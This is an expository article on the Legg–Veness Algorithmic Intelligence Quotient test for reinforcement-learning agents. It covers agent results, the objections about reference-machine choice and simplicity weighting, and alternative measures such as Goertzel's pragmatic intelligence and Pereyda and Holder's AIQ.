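VPG and PPO both started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. They started slowly because they collect a batch of experience before each update. With a batch of 250 cycles, an agent gets only four updates in an episode of 1,000 cycles, whereas Q-learning updates its table after every reward. Vadinský and Zeman found that batch size affected the results.

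In *AIQ-POA*, the released code for these agents, the GitHub user xvado00 warns that numerical errors become more frequent as the batches shrink. With batches of 10 cycles, the errors noticeably hurt performance, and they affect PPO more than VPG. The likely cause is that in some environments the "advantage", the difference between an action's result and what the agent expected, is almost always zero. This would happen in a program that gives the same reward in every cycle. It could also happen in a trivial program once the agent has found the best action and keeps choosing it. A low score can therefore reflect a fault in the software as well as poor learning.

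The agents came from Zeman's master's thesis, *Assessing Policy Optimization agents using Algorithmic IQ test* (2023), which also ported the test's code from Python 2 to Python 3. Zeman argued that the comparison between VPG and PPO resembled results on other benchmarks, and that this supported the AIQ test as an evaluation tool. The resemblance is encouraging, but a comparison of two closely related methods is weak evidence about a test of general intelligence.

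Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) evaluated deep Q-learning in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*. Dvorák's 2024 thesis on the same subject, *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, had compared two designs. Both store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, and the second adds another neural network to make learning more stable. Dvorák searched for good settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best settings found so far. Dvorák found no better settings for the first design than those in the original deep Q-learning research, but found significantly better ones for the second.

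Deep Q-learning is useful when there are too many situations to list in a table. The default BF 5 table has only 25 entries, so it is no surprise that neither design significantly outperformed ordinary Q-learning. The result reflects the small size of the environments more than the value of deep learning.

Such comparisons also depend on how well the ordinary Q-learning agent is tuned. *Explorative analysis of the effects of hyperparameters on Q-learning* (Dlouhý, 2025) tested 945 configurations of it, each on 10,000 environments for 100,000 cycles. Higher learning and exploration rates brought quick early gains, but lower rates gave better scores later. A comparison at a single episode length can therefore favour whichever agent has settings that suit that length.

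No language model appears to have a published score on the Legg–Veness test. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an "AIQ Benchmark" for generative AI, but this is a different test with a similar name. The benchmark's tasks resemble those of the WAIS-IV, a standard IQ test for adults, and include a 184-item vocabulary test weighted towards rare English words.

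A language model could take the Legg–Veness test by receiving each observation and reward as text and replying with the number of an action. The main obstacle is cost, since even a small test of 1,000 programs with 1,000 cycles each would require a million replies. At least half of the original programs would show only whether the model can find a single best action, or would show nothing.

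## Objections to weighting environments by program length

Filtering changes which programs enter the sample, but short programs still count the most, and the programming language still determines which environments have short programs. Critics objected to both features of universal intelligence before Legg and Veness built their test. They also objected that the measure does not account for computing resources or measure an agent's breadth separately.

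### The choice of programming language

Changing the reference machine can change an environment's complexity only by a limited amount. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, moving to the new language adds at most $c$ bits to an environment's complexity, and $c$ is the same for every environment.

A 100-bit interpreter barely changes the length of a million-bit program. But each bit halves an environment's weight, so 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and most of the total weight lies on much shorter programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) therefore warned in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the constant added by the interpreter may matter a great deal for small environments.

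A toy case shows how easily a ranking can be reversed. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and two agents. Each agent earns the full reward of 1 in one environment and nothing in the other.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and weight of A | 4 bits, 1/16 | 8 bits, 1/256 |
| Length and weight of B | 8 bits, 1/256 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
| Score of the agent that masters only A | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
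| Score of the agent that masters only B | 0.0039 | 0.0625 |

The first agent scores sixteen times as high as the second on machine 1, and the scores are reversed on machine 2, although neither agent has changed. A difference of four bits in program length is enough to cause this. That is little more than one BF instruction, since each of the ten instructions carries about 3.3 bits if all are equally likely. Differences between languages can be much larger, because multiplying two numbers takes several loops in BF but a single symbol in most other languages.

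A deliberately bad machine can do much worse. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment there is a reference machine that gives it half of all the weight and leaves almost nothing for the rest. Take chess as the favoured environment. The construction then goes like this:

1. The one-bit program `1` computes chess, which therefore has a weight of 1/2.
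2. A program that starts with one to nine zeros and then a 1 never halts.
3. Ten zeros followed by any ordinary program run that program as usual.

All ordinary programs are now ten bits longer, so their combined weight is at most 1/1,024. The machine can still compute everything that any other machine can. Deep Blue scores badly under Legg and Hutter's definition on an ordinary machine, but on this one it would score close to the maximum. Sampling programs at random would not help, because the AIQ test discards programs that never finish and more than 99% of the remaining sample would be chess.

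Jan Leike and Hutter went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI also needs a reference machine, to decide which explanations of its experience are simple. Leike and Hutter constructed machines that make AIXI start out almost certain that any departure from a particular policy leads to "hell", an environment that gives no further reward. As long as the policy earns some reward, AIXI follows it and never discovers that the belief is false. They also showed that any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some reference machine, and concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. AIXI is still the best agent by definition if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine, but only because the two then share a bias.

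Legg and Veness called this dependence perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They accepted that problematic reference machines exist, but believed that a fairly simple and natural one would give sensible results. This is a reasonable answer to Hibbard's example, since a language would not have chess built in by accident. It is less convincing for the toy case, where both machines could be ordinary. "Simple" is also hard to define, because measuring a machine's complexity requires another machine.

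Legg and Veness also argued that the choice matters less for very powerful agents that can train on sample environments before the test. The agents they tested had no such training, although tuning their settings on BF 5 partly served the same purpose.

Treating all environments equally does not solve the problem either. Hibbard considered environments that have a limited number of internal states and never return to the same state. If every such environment with a given number of states has the same weight, all agents get the same score. This is because for any environment that rewards a certain action in a certain state, there is another that is identical up to that point and gives a different reward. Agents therefore cannot use past experience to predict what comes next, and learning is useless. A test of intelligence needs some bias towards environments in which the past is a guide to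 the future.

Hibbard wanted that bias to come from the physical world. He proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical actions and observations, so that similar actions tend to have similar results. Legg and Veness considered a more realistic machine, perhaps with three-dimensional space and basic physics, but chose a simple one for their first tests because realistic machines are far harder to develop.

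There is very little evidence about how much the choice of reference machine matters in practice. In his journal paper, Vadinský listed dependence on the reference machine among the test's limits, but he varied only the number of symbols and observation cells within BF. The ranking of agents changed when he used more symbols, which gives reason to doubt that it would stay the same in another language, although the agents' settings may have caused the change. An unchanged ranking would also have been weak evidence, since BF 20 has the same instructions as BF 5 and so makes many of the same things easy to express.

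No one appears to have published AIQ scores for environments written in a second language. Štipl's two languages were only for writing solutions, and the experiments in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* still ran on BF 5. In 2011, Legg and Veness suggested an obvious candidate, the machine behind the C-test, which has three registers instead of a tape and would need only added instructions for reading actions and writing rewards. Until someone runs the same agents on that machine, or on another equally different from BF, Legg and Veness's claim that a natural machine behaves sensibly rests on what they called "one data point".

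### The weight on simple programs

Even with a perfectly natural language, the formula gives most of its weight to very few environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculated that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. They wrote that "a genius who is not very adept at simple things would score badly".

The AIQ test is less extreme than this. Legg and Veness found that programs of 10 symbols or fewer make up almost 40% of the sample, and that a significant share have 20 or more. Long programs appear because there are so many of them, although each one is very unlikely to be sampled. Legg and Veness inspected some of the programs and found those with fewer than 5 symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible.

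A long program may do something simple, so Vadinský's counts of pointless code and of random or trivial rewards support the objection better than the program lengths do.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave a further reason why complexity is a poor guide to difficulty. An environment with two actions might behave very simply unless the agent chooses one particular sequence of 20 actions, which opens up a complicated part. The description is long because it has to include the complicated part, but an agent acting at random has about a one in a million chance of reaching that part in its first 20 moves. The environment is therefore easy for nearly every agent. So adding more long programs to the sample would not necessarily make the test much harder.

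Hibbard questioned the use of Occam's razor to weight environments. The principle is a good reason for an agent to prefer short programs when explaining what it has seen, but an intelligence test uses programs to pose problems. Longer programs pose harder problems, so arguably they should count for more. Giving them more weight is impossible with infinitely many environments, so Hibbard set a minimum and a maximum size, which lets the examiner weight larger environments more heavily. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that it is unclear where to put the minimum, and that a test without simple environments cannot measure agents of low ability.

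Their solution was an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and which gives a more accurate score the longer it runs. It begins with the simplest environments and very short time limits. The environments become more complex when the agent earns high rewards and simpler when it earns low ones. The time allowed gradually increases, so that slow agents get a chance to respond. Their measure of complexity includes computing time as well as program length, and unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it can be computed.

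The test also admits only environments in which the agent can always influence its future rewards, even after a wrong move that does permanent damage. This rule would exclude the programs with purely random rewards that Vadinský found, but not trivial programs such as `,+.#`. The adaptive part of the test would deal with those by moving a successful agent on to harder environments.

In the version that includes time, the agent's speed also counts, because a faster agent can take more actions in the same period. The score accounts for the delay since the last action. Otherwise, an agent could collect a few lucky rewards and then stop acting to protect its average.

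In theory, this answers more of the objections than the AIQ test does, but the version researchers built was far simpler. *Přehled přístupů k vyhodnocování inteligence umělých systémů* (Vadinský, 2018), a review in Czech of ways to evaluate artificial intelligence, describes a 2011 prototype in which an agent moves around a small space while two processes follow fixed patterns and leave rewards and punishments behind them. The agent can see everything, its speed doesn't count, and the environments come from a much narrower class than all computable programs. Legg and Veness noted that people did no better than simple Q-learning on the prototype, and suspected that its simple random patterns suit algorithms better than humans.

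Vadinský agreed that the anytime design is more sophisticated in some respects, but the prototype leaves out its most important ideas. This was one reason he chose the AIQ test for his experiments and called it the most suitable practical candidate available. He based the choice on the literature and did not compare the two tests experimentally.

Vadinský also defended simple tasks. When a person does something difficult, such as playing chess well, we infer that they are intelligent, which is usually safe because we know that people can do many easier things. We can't assume this of a machine, since a chess program can beat the world champion and be unable to play noughts and crosses. The Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation, relies on the same inference from one complex ability to many simpler ones, and Vadinský thought it a mistake to assume that this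 inference always holds. A test of general intelligence should therefore check the simple abilities directly. This was his main objection to Hibbard's minimum size, though he accepted that some compromise would probably be necessary to stop simple environments from dominating the score.

The argument is a good reason to include simple tasks, but it doesn't justify giving them most of the weight. Once an agent has learned the best action in a few dozen trivial programs, testing the same ability in a third of the sample adds little. The anytime test also checks simple abilities, since every agent has to start with the simplest environments.

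### Computing cost, relevance and breadth

Legg and Hutter's definition counts only rewards. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2010 that this makes it a poor fit for real agents, which have limited resources, often set their own goals, and are adapted to certain kinds of environment by evolution or design. As Vadinský's review sets out, Goertzel proposed a measure he called pragmatic general intelligence:

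$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu, g, T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$ is how well agent $\pi$ achieves goal $g$ in environment $\mu$ during the period $T$. The weight $\nu(\mu)$ replaces $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and can be any probability distribution over environments, for example one that matches the situations people commonly face. The second weight, $\gamma(g,\mu)$, expresses how likely each goal is in that environment. Someone must choose these weights, and for some choices the sum may not be finite. Universal intelligence also requires choosing a reference machine, but that choice is less visible.

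A second version divides performance by a single number that combines the time, memory and energy the agent uses. This would overturn the AIQ results. The best learning agent's score in the original chart is at most about 1.7 times the worst (60 against 35), so any agent that used more than 1.7 times as much computing as Freq would rank below it, and MC-AIXI uses vastly more. That ranking might suit someone choosing software for a small device, but it seems perverse as a measure of ability, because it would place a quick mediocre agent above a slow brilliant one. Reporting resource use next to the score avoids this problem.

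Goertzel also wanted to measure breadth separately. He proposed listing the contexts (combinations of environment, goal and period) in which an agent is intelligent, scaling the agent's degrees of competence to add up to 1, and calculating their entropy, which is higher the more evenly they are spread. An agent equally competent in eight contexts has a breadth of 3 bits, and one competent in a single context has 0. He acknowledged that the calculation ignores how contexts are related. Eight slight variations on chess would count as much as eight entirely different tasks.

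In his 2016 slides, Vadinský planned to add two of these ideas to the AIQ test, computational efficiency and breadth. He did not list Goertzel's separate weights for goals and environments among the planned extensions, although he agreed in his review that a generality biased towards relevant tasks is sometimes more important than pure universality. The reaction times in his doctoral thesis partly measure efficiency. Breadth is harder to measure because an AIQ score combines how well an agent does with how widely it does well. An agent could score 50 by earning full rewards in half of the programs or half the possible reward in all of them. Scoring agents separately on each class of programs that Vadinský identified would at least distinguish these two cases.

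### Another test called AIQ

In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) propose a method that shares its initials with Legg and Veness's test but works differently and deals with related tasks more directly. Pereyda and Holder object that random sampling is unlikely to produce complex domains (their word for tests or tasks), and start from existing ones instead. They are particularly concerned about brittleness. For example, OpenAI Five played the video game Dota at a superhuman level under fixed conditions, but lost to very simple tricks once the public could play against it.

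Their method relies on two measurements:

- **Complexity:** they train neural networks of many sizes on a domain and find the smallest one that reaches each level of performance. The more capacity this takes across all the levels, the more complex the domain.
- **Dissimilarity:** they mix two domains in varying proportions and retrain a system on each mixture. If its performance stays close to a straight line between its results on the two separate domains, they count the domains as similar.

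These measurements place each domain at a point in a space. The point's distance from the origin represents the domain's complexity, and its distance from other points represents how much the domain differs from theirs. An agent's performance in each domain, from 0 to 1, determines how far that point moves towards the origin. The agent's score is the volume of the shape enclosed by the points and the origin. Complex domains therefore count for more, unlike in the Legg–Veness test, where they count for less, and a near-copy of an existing domain adds almost nothing to the score.

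The volume also favors breadth much more strongly than an average does. If three domains are so different that each adds its own dimension, an agent that scores 0.9 on all three has 73% of the full volume. An agent that scores 1 on two of them and 0 on the third averages 0.67, but its volume is zero because the shape is flat.

Pereyda and Holder avoid the reference machine, but their scores depend on other choices. They acknowledge that the distances between domains vary with the networks used to measure them. Someone also has to decide which domains to include. Their first suite has only six: four sets of images to classify and two versions of a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They chose these because their similarity and complexity are intuitively clear. Most are trivial for modern systems.
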